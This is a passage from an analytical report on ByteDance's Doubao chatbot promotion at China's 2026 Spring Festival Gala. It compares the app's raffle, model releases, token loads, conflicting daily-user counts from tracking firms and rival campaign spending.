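The raffle also limited the cost of the products. Alibaba owed another 25 yuan for every new person who claimed a voucher, while ByteDance would give away the same 100,000 products whether 50 million or 150 million people entered. ByteDance still had to pay for the computing that extra users needed, but the products cost less per person as more people entered. The raffle therefore suited the Gala, which could bring in a huge crowd at once. Without the television audience, it would have been much riskier.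 If only 10 million people had entered, products worth 1.5 billion yuan would have cost 150 yuan per person.

The main drawback is that almost all entrants would win nothing that required them to use Doubao the next day. In the example, more than 99.9 percent would win no product, though they might get a small red packet. Even the winner of a Doubao-powered drone could fly it without opening the Doubao app.

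Alibaba's voucher at least gave people practice in ordering through Qwen. ByteDance's raffle was better suited to getting people to try an app than to showing them a lasting use for it. The only uses it introduced were greetings and portraits, which were tied to one week of the year.

### New models before the holiday

ByteDance also released new AI models that week. On Thursday 12 February it unveiled Seedance 2.0, the video model it was using for the Gala's ink horses. Clips had already spread widely, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and Reuters' *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reported that the model had impressed Elon Musk. *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Hollywood organizations had accused it of "blatantly" violating copyright and of using actors' likenesses without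 permission. On 14 February, the day after the cash draws began, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0, a new version of the model behind the app, along with the image model Seedream 5.0. GDN Online linked the timing to the previous Spring Festival, when DeepSeek's sudden fame had caught both ByteDance and Alibaba off guard. Another DeepSeek model was widely expected, and ByteDance released its own first. GMT8 Press thought that Seedance had drawn attention back to ByteDance after its rivals' giveaways had overshadowed news of the Gala partnership. The image and video models also suited the campaign, because newcomers making a New Year portrait would notice a better picture much sooner than better reasoning.

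## New Year's Eve: Doubao on the Gala, 16 February

The Gala began at 8 p.m. and lasted almost five hours. The cloud company Volcano Engine was the official partner, but Caixin judged the Doubao app more visible. Doubao appeared in slogans, in sketches and as a voice assistant.

### Doubao on stage

In the sketch "Grandma's Favorite", a grandmother takes a picture with her phone before greeting her visiting grandson, then asks Doubao a question. The character suited the promotion because many of the people who had never tried a chatbot were her age. A sketch starring the veteran performer Cai Ming, apparently the same one, had a robot grandson that did backflips and joked about whether a grandmother would save her human or robot grandson from a river first. Cheng Zi thought the humor worked partly because audiences had recently watched Doubao spar with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao at a public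 event.

ByteDance's models helped the robots understand and speak. Unitree's robots also performed martial arts with young kung fu students in one of the most talked-about acts of the night, but accounts of the show do not link Doubao to their balance or kicks.

The most elaborate AI visuals were in a song about flower gods. Twelve celebrities each had their own scene, with effects such as osmanthus blossoms falling at a touch and flowers growing from the tip of a brush. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, had to show petals opening slowly in close-up, where viewers would easily notice any flicker or distortion, according to Stock News. The hosts revealed only after the segment that Doubao's image and video models had made the visuals. In another number, five digital doubles of the dancer Liu Haocun copied Liu's movements, and their shadows changed with the camera angle. Cheng Zi took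 this as a sign that computers were drawing them live.

The ink horses that the directors had requested a month earlier became a sequence about a minute long. Engineers made still images for key moments and built the motion around them. At the busiest stage they sometimes produced 100 or more versions a week, and they used the directors' comments to train the model further. Seedance produced video at 720p, which was too small for the broadcast. An 8K picture has 36 times as many pixels, so the team built a separate system to enlarge the footage.

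The live stream carried captions called "Doubao Interpretation" below the picture. During a segment from Yibin, in Sichuan, they explained what the fish swimming beside the performers symbolized. Doubao also translated lyrics, and on-screen cues invited viewers to ask it about the songs, according to Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge*. Two days earlier, Alibaba's Qwen had similarly explained peony symbolism and the origins of an ancient ball game from the corner of the screen during Henan's gala.

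The hosts encouraged viewers most directly, telling them throughout the evening to open the Doubao app and make a New Year greeting or profile picture. This was also how viewers entered the prize draw.

### The audience of 677 million

The Gala had reached 677 million viewers by midnight across all platforms, including television and online, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). That total leaves out anyone who first tuned in after midnight. China Daily does not give a minimum viewing time, and "reached" suggests that a few minutes may have been enough. The audience at any one moment, such as when a host mentioned Doubao, was therefore probably smaller.

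The same article reports 13.5 billion views on new media, about 20 for each of the 677 million viewers. One person can add many views by opening a stream several times or watching clips. *No Cross-talk for the First Time in 43 Years*, by Li, Yang and Yu, cites a later total of 23.063 billion, which shows how quickly views accumulate after a broadcast. It also reports the Gala's highest market share in 13 years. Market share is normally the percentage of people watching television at the time who are watching a particular program, so it can rise even when the program has fewer viewers.

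The figure of 677 million viewers is much easier to believe than the 1.4 billion that the lawyer Barbara Li gave in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, which is roughly the entire population of China. Even if all of the roughly 100 million people who used Doubao that day had watched the Gala, they would have made up only about 15 percent of those viewers.

### What the 1.9 billion interactions covered

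ByteDance released its results on 17 February. It reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, more than 50 million avatars and more than 100 million greetings.

Reports differed on the period those numbers covered. Pan and Goh wrote for Reuters that Doubao had handled the 1.9 billion during the show, and Caixin, Semafor and Barbara Li gave the same period. But Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) reported that Doubao had given 1.9 billion as its total for 16 February. Cheng Zi also wrote that the figure covered all of New Year's Eve.

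The 1.9 billion figure more likely covers the whole day. Nikkei Asia attributed the date to Doubao's own statement, and a reporter could easily shorten "on New Year's Eve" to "during the Gala". If ByteDance had reached 1.9 billion in five hours, it would have had little reason to present that as the total for a day. Cheng Zi adds that ByteDance provided its figures during the program, which continued past midnight. Before the program ended, ByteDance could have announced a complete total for 16 February but not for the show.

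The 1.9 billion interactions average about 1.3 million a minute over 24 hours, but would average more than 6 million a minute over the broadcast alone.

The period covered by the greeting and avatar totals is even less certain. Nikkei Asia reported the greetings total for the day, Barbara Li reported both totals for the broadcast, and Cheng Zi reported both for the holiday campaign, which had offered these features since 10 February. If Cheng Zi is right, people made some of the greetings and avatars before the Gala began.

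It is also unclear what ByteDance counted as an interaction. Reuters called them queries, while Dao Insights included everything from tapping a prompt to generating a reply. The reported greetings and avatars add up to about 150 million, or 8 percent of the 1.9 billion interactions. Ordinary questions must account for some of the rest, and taps on the campaign page may account for much of it. With 100 million users, the average would be 19 interactions each, which is a lot of questions to ask on a family holiday but easier to explain if taps counted.

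### The busiest minute

After a host invited viewers to take part, Doubao's usage peaked at 9:46 p.m., when the model processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute. The time comes from a machine-generated timeline attached to Caixin's report. The timeline entry gives the date as 9 February instead of 16 February, but is otherwise consistent with Cheng Zi's account, which places the peak at the start of the second round of audience interaction.

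Semafor converted 63.3 billion tokens into about 47 billion English words, though most of the text was presumably Chinese. Token totals also usually include users' input as well as the model's output.

The peak looks less exceptional next to the Doubao model's ordinary workload. In late December, the model processed an average of 63 trillion tokens a day, according to Zhang and Xing. That is about 44 billion a minute, and the Gala peak was 1.45 times that rate.

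This comparison works only if both figures cover the same services. The daily total covers the whole Doubao model, which more than a million businesses and developers used. Cheng Zi describes the peak as the model's "inference throughput", meaning the work a trained model does to answer requests. Barbara Li attributes it to Doubao's language models. Both descriptions suggest the peak also included business use, but neither rules out that it counted only the app.

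The December average was also out of date by the time of the Gala. Daily use passed 120 trillion tokens in March, double the level three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). Steady growth between those dates would put daily use at about 90 trillion tokens by mid-February. The table compares the Gala peak with the average minute at each stage, including the 180 trillion tokens a day that 李 (2026) reported in June in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*.

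| Period | Tokens a day | Average minute | Gala peak compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 63 trillion | 44 billion | 1.45 times |
| Mid-February 2026, assuming steady growth | about 90 trillion | about 62 billion | about the same |
| March 2026 | 120 trillion | 83 billion | 0.76 times |
| June 2026 | 180 trillion | 125 billion | 0.51 times |

The February estimate could be too high, because much of the recent growth may have come after the holiday. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, credited that growth to AI video and to agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Cheng Yu (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, also linked it to business demand. The peak was therefore probably between 1 and 1.45 times an average minute for that time of year.

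Even so, the load from the Doubao app may have risen several times over. ByteDance's reported totals do not separate app use from business use, so this estimate assumes that the app normally used 9 billion of the 44 billion tokens a minute and businesses used the other 35 billion. Most offices were closed on New Year's Eve, so business use was probably low. If it fell by half, the app would have used about 46 billion tokens in the peak minute, five times its normal amount. If it did not fall at all, the app would still have used about three times its normal amount.

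### Why greetings are harder to serve than cash

To hand out a red packet, a server checks that the person is eligible, chooses an amount and records it. A company can calculate the amounts before the show and transfer the money later. The hard part is handling an enormous number of small requests at once.

A chatbot does much more work for each request. It writes a greeting one token at a time, repeating the model's calculations for each one. A specialized chip can work on many replies together, but it has to keep each request and unfinished reply in memory, and once that memory is full, other people have to wait. Pictures usually take even more computing, because most image models start with random noise and refine it in steps.

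Timing makes this more expensive. Suppose a host's invitation brings in 10 million requests, and each needs one second of a chip's time. A company would need about 167,000 chips to finish them all within a minute, but fewer than 17,000 if it could spread them over ten minutes. The host's invitation is a problem for the engineers because it is designed to make everyone act at once.

Volcano Engine estimates that an AI visual takes at least 100,000 times as much computing as a red packet. By that estimate, 50 million avatars would have needed at least 70 times as much computing as all 70.3 billion red-packet interactions on Douyin during the 2021 Gala. ByteDance may have produced some of the avatars before New Year's Eve, which would have reduced the load on the night.

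A cloud company can manage such a peak by queuing requests, shortening replies, or using a smaller model for simple greetings. It can also reassign chips that business customers aren't using, and many were probably idle on New Year's Eve. The team had finished the stage visuals for the ink horses in advance, so they would not have added to the demand for chips during the show.

Before the Gala, Volcano Engine cited its experience in 2021 as evidence that it could expand capacity quickly and keep services stable. That experience was useful for handling a sudden surge of users, but red packets had not tested its ability to generate text and images for them. Stock News named peak computing demand as the main challenge, but did not report how many chips Volcano Engine set aside or how it divided the work among them.

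Cheng Zi, Reuters and Nikkei Asia mention no outage during the show. Alibaba's trouble with Qwen ten days earlier made news almost immediately, so a failure on that scale in front of the Gala's audience would probably have been reported too. But ByteDance's reported figures don't include waiting times or failed requests, and slow replies or a few minutes of errors could easily have gone unreported.

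## How far Doubao's daily users rose: the counts published in late February and March

After the Gala, ByteDance announced totals for interactions, greetings and avatars, but reports of the announcement give no number of users. Outside trackers published user counts over the next six weeks. On 25 February, Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, about four times its level in early February, according to AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots. That implies roughly 25 million daily users in early February. In QuestMobile's data, the peak was higher but the rise was much smaller, from 84 million on 10 February to 144.5 million on the day of the Gala, or about 1.7 times.

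Most of the other evidence fits QuestMobile's figures. Doubao's daily users probably rose by 70 to 95 percent, depending on the baseline, rather than fourfold. That is still a very large increase for an app that was already China's biggest chatbot.

### The counts side by side

Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) details Morgan Stanley's review of the holiday campaigns, which used QuestMobile's data. Shi and Guo's *Monthly App Tracker* (2026), written for the Japanese brokerage Nomura, used QuestMobile's monthly averages. It reports that Doubao averaged 95.8 million daily users in February, 21.3 million more than in January, which implies a January average of 74.5 million.

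A machine-generated summary attached to Caixin's article on the subsidy war gives Doubao 78.7 million daily users on 7 February. It does not name a tracker, but its figure for Qwen that day, 73.5 million, matches QuestMobile's, so the Doubao figure is probably QuestMobile's too. The app-data firm Diandian counted 100 million daily Doubao users in China on New Year's Eve, according to its *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026). The "tofu buns" are Doubao, whose name means "bean bun". Tencent announced on 18 February that its Yuanbao app had passed 50 million daily users, according to KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs*. Nikkei Asia reported the data company MoonFox's ranking of the apps, but no daily counts.

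| Source of the count | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB, early February | about 25 million (implied) | under 10 million | 20 million |
| AICPB, peak | over 100 million, 16 Feb | 30 million, 16 Feb | 50 million, 16 Feb |
| QuestMobile, Morgan Stanley's baseline | 84 million, 10 Feb | about 17 million | 7 million, January |
| QuestMobile, peak | 144.5 million, 16 Feb | 73.5 million, 7 Feb | 40.5 million, 16 Feb |
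| QuestMobile, January average | 74.5 million | 5.7 million | 7 million |
| QuestMobile, February average | 95.8 million | 38 million | 17.2 million |
| Caixin's summary, 7 February | 78.7 million | 73.5 million | not given |
| Diandian, 16 February | 100 million | not given | not given |
| Tencent, announced 18 February | not given | not given | over 50 million |
| MoonFox, order only | first | third | second |

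Doubao leads in every count, but the trackers disagree on second place. AICPB and MoonFox put Yuanbao ahead of Qwen, while QuestMobile puts Qwen's daily peak at 1.8 times Yuanbao's. The gap in weekly users is wider. Qwen had 127 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, after its busiest week, while Yuanbao reached 56 million in its best week.

AICPB's monthly ranking also puts Qwen ahead of Yuanbao. Yicai (2026) reported on 3 March that AICPB ranked Doubao second and Qwen third in the world by monthly users, behind ChatGPT. The English text gives Qwen 2.03 billion users, which is more than the population of China and almost certainly a mistranslation of 203 million. Tencent claimed 114 million monthly users for Yuanbao. Qwen could have had fewer users than Yuanbao on New Year's Eve and still reached far more people over the month if different people claimed its free tea on different days.

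### Why the counts differ

The trackers disclose little about how they count. According to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026), QuestMobile's report on the first half of 2026 measured "AI-native" apps separately from AI plug-ins and from the assistants that device makers build into their products. If QuestMobile did the same in February, its count probably left out people who used Doubao only inside Douyin. *Mobile Ad Traffic Insights* (Lin and Wu, 2026) used MoonFox's data and described the figures as estimates from large samples, small surveys and predictive models. Pan and Goh called AICPB's data a private survey and did not explain its method.

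The reasons for the gaps are therefore mostly a matter of inference, and they seem to differ from app to app.

The differences between the Yuanbao counts are the easiest to explain. The two baselines could both be right, because QuestMobile's 7 million is for January, while AICPB's 20 million dates from early February, when Tencent had already started handing out red packets. At the peak, QuestMobile's 40.5 million is about a fifth below the 50 million that Tencent announced. Tencent could count people on computers as well as phones, and it may also have counted some of those who used Yuanbao inside WeChat, where the chatbot is available, as Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) explains. AICPB's peak figure matches Tencent's, but AICPB published a week later and may have used the company's number.

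User counts can depend heavily on which app is measured, as Baidu's results show. The company said on 10 February that monthly users of its Ernie assistant had quadrupled since its red-packet campaign began, according to Caixin. But the separate Ernie app's average daily users rose by only about 100,000 in February, to 690,000, according to QuestMobile. Baidu ran much of its campaign inside its search app, so most of the new users probably never opened the separate one. Some of the difference also comes from comparing monthly users with daily users.

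Qwen's counts are harder to reconcile. AICPB put its peak at 30 million daily users on New Year's Eve, while QuestMobile put it at 73.5 million on 7 February, the second day of the free-tea offer. Alibaba has not published an official daily count, according to Michigan Public, but it did report that users placed about 120 million orders from 6 to 12 February, or roughly 17 million a day. That rate is consistent with QuestMobile's estimates that 14.8 million people took part in the promotion on the first day and 19.7 million on the second, about a quarter of Qwen's users on each day.

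AICPB's count is harder to reconcile with the number of orders. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, it must have received more than one order for every two users, day after day. That is possible, because people could collect several vouchers by inviting friends. But the date of AICPB's peak is also odd. A peak at the start of the offer, when crowds overloaded Qwen, makes more sense than one ten days later.

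The peaks for Doubao may not conflict. "Over 100 million" is a minimum, which QuestMobile's 144.5 million exceeds, and Diandian likewise described Doubao as reaching the 100 million mark. If the other two trackers' actual estimates were close to 100 million, the unusual audience is a likely reason for the difference. Diandian found that Doubao had a much higher share of users over 50 than similar apps, and the Gala was aimed partly at grandparents. A tracker with few older people in its panel could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the number of users that night.

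The trackers may also define an active user differently. One firm might count anybody who opens the app, while another might require a few seconds of use or a message to the chatbot. Doubao's lottery page would have produced many borderline cases, such as television viewers who opened the app only to look at the prizes. None of the reports gives AICPB's or QuestMobile's definition.

### Testing the fourfold rise

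The disagreement over Doubao is mainly about the baseline. AICPB's early-February level works out at about 25 million daily users, a third of QuestMobile's January average. The choice of day can't explain the gap, because Doubao had 78.7 million users on Saturday 7 February and 84 million the following Tuesday. QuestMobile's data would have to show an extraordinary drop on some other day in early February to come near 25 million.

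36Kr's December report of 100 million daily users makes the low baseline even less likely. If the report was right, a fall to 25 million by early February would mean that the app had lost three-quarters of its daily users in about six weeks, then regained them all by the Gala. QuestMobile's data show no sign of such a fall. Doubao had 155 million weekly users in December and averaged 179 million in early 2026, though the later average may include some of the holiday.

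A count of 25 million daily users also fits poorly with December's 155 million weekly users. Over a week, 25 million daily users make 175 million days of use, an average of 1.1 days for each weekly user. Nearly everyone would have had to open Doubao on only one day a week. That would be strange for the country's most popular chatbot, since some people rely on it for work or school. At 84 million a day and 179 million a week, the average is 3.3 days, which is much more believable. Because this test combines figures from two trackers, it does not show that AICPB's number is impossible, only that it is hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's.

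Quadrupling from QuestMobile's 84 million would also have taken Doubao to 336 million daily users, half of the Gala's reported audience, and no tracker found a peak close to that.

AICPB's baselines for the other two apps look reasonable. Its count of under 10 million for Qwen is compatible with QuestMobile's January average of 5.7 million, and the start of Tencent's campaign can explain the difference for Yuanbao. A panel that was too small or poorly scaled would probably have made all three baselines too low, so the problem seems to be specific to Doubao.

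One possible explanation is that AICPB used a stricter definition of an active user, such as someone who sends the chatbot a request. Many people might open Doubao on an ordinary day without asking it anything, whereas the Gala draw required viewers to generate something. Under that definition, a fourfold increase could be real. A stricter definition would also help explain Qwen's low peak. But it should have lowered Yuanbao's peak too, and AICPB's figure for Yuanbao is higher than QuestMobile's.

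Alternatively, AICPB's estimate for early February may have covered only some of Doubao's users, perhaps those on one kind of phone, while its peak figure covered them all. AICPB may also have taken the two numbers from different sources. Either mistake would inflate the growth rate even if each number was correct for what it measured. No direct evidence supports these explanations, but a faulty baseline is much easier to believe than an unnoticed fall of 75 million daily users.

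The December report also casts some doubt on QuestMobile's figures. If Doubao had 100 million daily users at the end of 2025, QuestMobile's January average is about a quarter too low. ByteDance's sources may have used a broader count or described an unusually busy day. QuestMobile's peak of 144.5 million is only 45 percent higher than their 100 million. But that comparison mixes a company count with an outside estimate, and ByteDance's own count for the Gala may have been well above QuestMobile's.

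Comparing QuestMobile's figures only with each other is safer. Doubao's peak was 1.7 times its 10 February level, 1.8 times its 7 February level and 1.9 times its January average. The 1.7 figure may slightly understate the promotion's effect, because ByteDance opened its campaign page on 10 February and some of that day's 84 million users may have come to make New Year portraits. The 1.9 figure may overstate the effect, because Doubao was probably still growing without the Gala's help.

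### What it meant to win

Pan and Goh described Doubao as the winner of the holiday battle, and Nikkei Asia called it the biggest winner. Both descriptions are fair in that Doubao had the most users, but it also had the most before the battle began. QuestMobile counted 84 million users on 10 February, more than either rival reached on its best day, so Doubao would have won on this measure without appearing in the Gala.

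If AICPB's baseline were right, Doubao's 25 million daily users would have put it barely ahead of Yuanbao in early February, and Yuanbao's later peak of 50 million would have been twice that baseline. The Gala would then have kept Doubao from losing its lead. Because the evidence for that baseline is weak, it is more likely that the Gala extended a lead that was already large.

Qwen briefly came close to Doubao, trailing by 5.2 million daily users on 7 February, according to the figures in Caixin's summary. Many people may have used both apps that day and been counted in both totals. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who preferred Doubao, told NPR that the free milk tea had been a reason to try Qwen.

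The table compares the three apps. The user and time figures come from QuestMobile, and the final row comes from Caixin.

| Measure | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak daily users | 144.5 million | 73.5 million | 40.5 million |
| Daily users added, baseline to peak | 60.5 million | 56.5 million | 33.5 million |
| Peak divided by baseline | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Rise in average daily users, January to February | 21.3 million | 32.7 million | 10.2 million |
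| Daily minutes per user, 16 to 22 February | 8.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Rank among free iPhone apps, 17 February | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |

Doubao's lead in users added is much smaller than its lead in total users, and the baselines come from different times: Morgan Stanley started from 10 February for Doubao and from January for Yuanbao. Its baseline of 17 million daily users for Qwen is puzzling, because Wallstreetcn also gives 17 million as Qwen's average number of weekly users before the campaign. Daily and weekly totals can be equal only if every user opens the app every day. The 17 million may be a weekly figure mistaken for a daily one, or Qwen may have grown quickly in the days between Alibaba's announcement and the first free tea.

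Measuring all three apps from their January averages avoids this problem. On that basis, Doubao added 70 million daily users, Qwen 67.8 million and Yuanbao 33.5 million. Doubao still comes first, but by only 2.2 million. QuestMobile's and Tencent's figures for Yuanbao's peak differed by about 10 million, so Doubao's lead is too small to rank it above Qwen with any confidence.

Measured by monthly average, Qwen gained 32.7 million daily users between January and February, about 50% more than Doubao, and Shi and Guo judged that its campaign had produced the largest gain. Alibaba gave people a reason to use Qwen for most of the month, while ByteDance concentrated its promotion on a few days and one night. Comparing monthly averages instead of peaks therefore favors Qwen.

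Growth rates make the smaller apps look stronger. Yuanbao's peak was 5.8 times its baseline, but it started with only 7 million daily users. At that rate, Doubao would have grown from 84 million daily users to 487 million. Qwen's growth rate depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. Its peak was 4.3 times the 17 million that Morgan Stanley used, but nearly 13 times its January average. AICPB's figures give yet another ranking, with Yuanbao last at 2.5 times its early-February level.

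Doubao did best on time spent. Its users averaged 8.7 minutes a day in the week of the Gala, down from 10.2 minutes before. Yuanbao's users averaged 7 minutes a day that week, and their average over the three weeks of its campaign was about a third below the January level.

Doubao's average time per user was likely to drop, since people who open an app for a lottery tend not to stay long. If the 84 million people who used it before the campaign still averaged 10.2 minutes, the extra 60.5 million would have averaged 6.6 minutes. This assumes that the weekly average also applied to New Year's Eve and that regular users did not cut back during the holiday. Both assumptions are doubtful, but even half of 6.6 minutes would be enough to make a greeting and enter a draw.

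The average time users spent on Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of the Gala. Morgan Stanley thought the quality of its users' engagement needed improvement. However, time is a poor measure of a shopping assistant, because a person who orders a milk tea in three minutes has done what Alibaba wanted.

The App Store ranking on 17 February, the day after the Gala, looks least like a victory for Doubao. Afu, a health chatbot from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, was first among free iPhone apps in China. Yuanbao was second, Doubao third and Qwen fourth. Afu's promotion included an appearance in a Gala sketch called "Blood Pressure Monitor" and an offer of 16.8 yuan to new users, according to Diandian.

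Doubao's third place on the iPhone download chart is a weak sign of how many people the Gala reached. Apps that people do not already have tend to rank higher on download charts, and tens of millions of people had Doubao before New Year's Eve and could enter the draw without downloading it again. The chart also leaves out Android phones, and Diandian found that Doubao dominated both downloads and activity once Android was included.

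Yuanbao led the chart for the first five days of February and Qwen from 6 to 13 February. About a week after the Gala, Doubao was first, Qwen second, Afu fourth and Yuanbao twenty-fifth, according to Deep News' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* (2026). Public discussion followed a different pattern from downloads and use. Of 371 trending topics about AI models on the social network Weibo between 1 and 18 February, 190 concerned Qwen, 53 Yuanbao and 42 Doubao's Gala partnership, although Doubao's video model, Seedance, drew separate attention.

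## What drove the surge and what it cost

The Gala and the prize draws during it probably account for most of Doubao's jump on New Year's Eve. Doubao's existing lead, its place inside Douyin, the new AI models and the holiday itself may all have helped, but none fits the timing as well. The effects of the television exposure and the prizes are much harder to separate, because viewers got both at once.

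Morgan Stanley estimates that ByteDance spent at least 1.5 billion yuan, or about 25 yuan for each daily user added at the peak. That looks cheap compared with Alibaba's 88 yuan, but Morgan Stanley gave no amount for the Gala partnership.

### The days before the peak

Pan and Goh wrote that the Gala partnership "likely helped" Doubao, and Nikkei Asia attributed Doubao's lead partly to it, but neither tried to measure the effect. The table shows ByteDance's releases and promotions alongside the available user counts and App Store rankings.

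| February | Event | Doubao's daily users | Rank among free iPhone apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Second day of Qwen's free tea | 78.7 million | 3rd |
| 10 | ByteDance announces prizes and opens the campaign page | 84 million | 2nd |
| 12 | Seedance 2.0 arrives in Doubao | – | – |
| 13 | Cash draw starts at 8 p.m. | – | – |
| 14 | ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 | – | – |
| 15 | Nine-day public holiday begins | – | 3rd |
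| 16 | Gala, with three rounds of draws | 144.5 million | – |
| 17 | Day after the Gala | – | 3rd |

The ranking for 15 February is approximate. It comes from a machine-generated summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026), which reported that Doubao had dropped to third.

Doubao's gain of more than 60 million users may have taken up to six days, because Wallstreetcn's longer account of a Morgan Stanley review dated the starting figure of 84 million to 10 February. Wallstreetcn's shorter account of the same review, *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), described the gain as happening "in a single day", which would mean the Gala caused nearly all of it. Published reports give no daily user counts for 11 to 15 February, so it is unclear whether the cash draw or the new models had already brought people in before the Gala.

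Even so, a gradual rise is unlikely to explain most of the surge. Doubao gained 5.3 million daily users between 7 and 10 February, or about 1.8 million a day. At that pace it would have had about 95 million by 16 February, 50 million short of the actual peak. This projection is rough because it uses only two days, a Saturday and a Tuesday, but without the Gala, growth would have had to become far faster to close the gap.

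Doubao's existing lead can't explain a sudden jump either, though it made one easier. About 179 million people used the app in an ordinary week, compared with 84 million on 10 February, so about 95 million weekly users didn't open it on a given day. They could have accounted for all 60.5 million extra users on New Year's Eve without any new downloads.

Doubao also gained some new or returning users, many of whom may have downloaded the app before the Gala or already had it on their phones. It had 253 million users in the week of 16 to 22 February, 74 million more than its earlier weekly average.

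Asia Society credited the video app Douyin with boosting Doubao's user base, but ByteDance had begun connecting the two apps more than a year earlier. Douyin could still have contributed to the jump if ByteDance promoted Doubao there more heavily that week. Douyin also streamed the Gala, so some viewers were already using a ByteDance app when the hosts mentioned Doubao.

### Seedance and downloads after the holiday

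Of the new models, Seedance 2.0 was the most likely to attract users. ByteDance added it on 12 February to Doubao and to Jimeng, its app for making images and videos, according to Huanqiu's *字节发布Seedance 2.0,豆包、即梦官宣接入*. Users of either phone app could verify their identity with a recording and then put a digital double of themselves in a video. The computer and web versions did not accept real faces, which gave people a good reason to install a phone app.

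Doubao 2.0 was easier to miss. Users had to select "Expert" mode to try its most capable version, according to Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布豆包大模型2.0,主打真实世界复杂任务执行力*. Someone who opened the app to make a greeting and enter a draw had little reason to switch modes.

Diandian called Seedance a key factor in Doubao's continued growth after the holiday, when daily downloads reached new highs and the app rose to first place in the App Store. Diandian credited the Gala for Doubao's earlier rise past Qwen and Yuanbao in iPhone downloads after 16 February.

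The rankings show no immediate boost from Seedance. Doubao ranked second two days before the model arrived and third about three days after. But Ant Group's health app, Afu, passed Qwen to take first place on 14 February, according to Diandian Data's *The AI search index has reached a new high* (2026). Doubao could therefore have dropped a place even if its downloads did not fall.

Doubao's later rise to first place is also ambiguous, because it came at about the time Afu's cash offer to new users ended. The record downloads are better evidence of real growth, since they don't depend on how rivals were doing, but they don't show how many people came for Seedance and how many had heard about Doubao from relatives over the holiday.

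Jimeng is a useful comparison because it got Seedance on the same day as Doubao but did not have Doubao's prize campaign. Its monthly users rose by only 3 percent in February, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shi and Guo's report. Kling, Kuaishou's competing video app, lost 2 percent despite releasing a new model a week earlier. Doubao's average daily users rose by 29 percent in the same month.

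Seedance seems to have had a larger effect on spending. Jimeng's gross revenue rose 270 percent from a year before, compared with 166 percent for Kling. Seedance may have attracted serious video makers more than casual users.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Sensor Tower's figures cover only the phone apps, and Shi and Guo thought both companies might earn most of their video revenue on the web. People curious about Seedance could also try it in Doubao without installing Jimeng. Still, if Seedance had brought in tens of millions of people by 16 February, there should be some sign of it in Jimeng's numbers. Seedance more likely helped Doubao keep attracting downloads after the Gala.

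### How much was due to New Year's Eve itself

Yuanbao also peaked on 16 February, although Tencent had no part in the Gala. AICPB recorded Qwen's peak on the same day. Part of Doubao's rise may therefore have come from the holiday itself.

Interest in AI apps was already high before the broadcast. Diandian Data's index of App Store searches for AI reached a six-month high on 15 February, which the firm attributed to the companies' promotions. Some of the people searching would probably have tried Doubao even if it had not appeared on television.

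But not every chatbot gained users over the holiday. Qwen's weekly users fell from 165 million to 127 million in the week beginning New Year's Eve, according to QuestMobile data reported by Wallstreetcn. Baidu's separate Ernie app lost 27 percent of its weekly users, even though Baidu was still giving out red packets and partnering with Beijing's gala. A weekly total can fall even if usage rose on one day, but these declines make it unlikely that the holiday alone raised Doubao's daily users by more than 70 percent.

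Yuanbao's peak does not isolate the holiday's effect either. According to Diandian, Tencent introduced new features that day for making red-packet covers and festive posts for WeChat, with a chance of winning hidden red packets. Pan and Goh also described the app's growth since early February as steady, and its campaign had been running for more than two weeks, so that day may have added only the last few million users.

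### Why the Gala and the prizes are hard to separate

Doubao's busiest minute came just after a host invited viewers to take part, which is the strongest evidence that the broadcast itself brought people to the app. But the invitation also opened a new round of interaction, and viewers knew there were prizes. Those who responded may have wanted to win a robot or just been curious about what the host was describing.

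The cash draw that began on 13 February was the closest thing to a test of prizes without the Gala. User counts for the next two days would roughly show its effect, although it offered only cash, mostly in tiny amounts. There was no test of the Gala without prizes, even in earlier years, because WeChat, Baidu, Kuaishou and Douyin also gave away money when they were on it.

AICPB contrasted Doubao's visibility through the Gala with Yuanbao's cash incentives. This is a fair description of each company's emphasis, but Doubao also gave away cash.

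ByteDance could use its logs to count the people who entered the draws that night, but not to tell how many of them would have opened Doubao anyway. To find that out, it would have needed a similar group of viewers who didn't know about the prizes, which was hardly possible when the offer was on national television.

The exposure and the prizes probably also made each other more effective, since the prizes gave the hosts something to announce and the Gala gave the draw an enormous audience. Suppose the Gala alone would have brought in 20 million extra users and the prizes alone 10 million, but together they brought in 50 million. There would be no correct way to divide the remaining 20 million between the two.

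### What the companies spent

Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies spent a combined total of more than 8 billion yuan, which Michigan Public reported as more than $1.1 billion. Diandian published separate estimates from DataEye Research Institute for the three largest campaigns.

| App | Company's announced budget | Morgan Stanley's estimate | DataEye's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 billion yuan | over 5 billion | 6 billion |
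| Doubao | no total announced | far over 1.5 billion | 1.5–2 billion |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Ernie | 500 million yuan | 500 million | not given |

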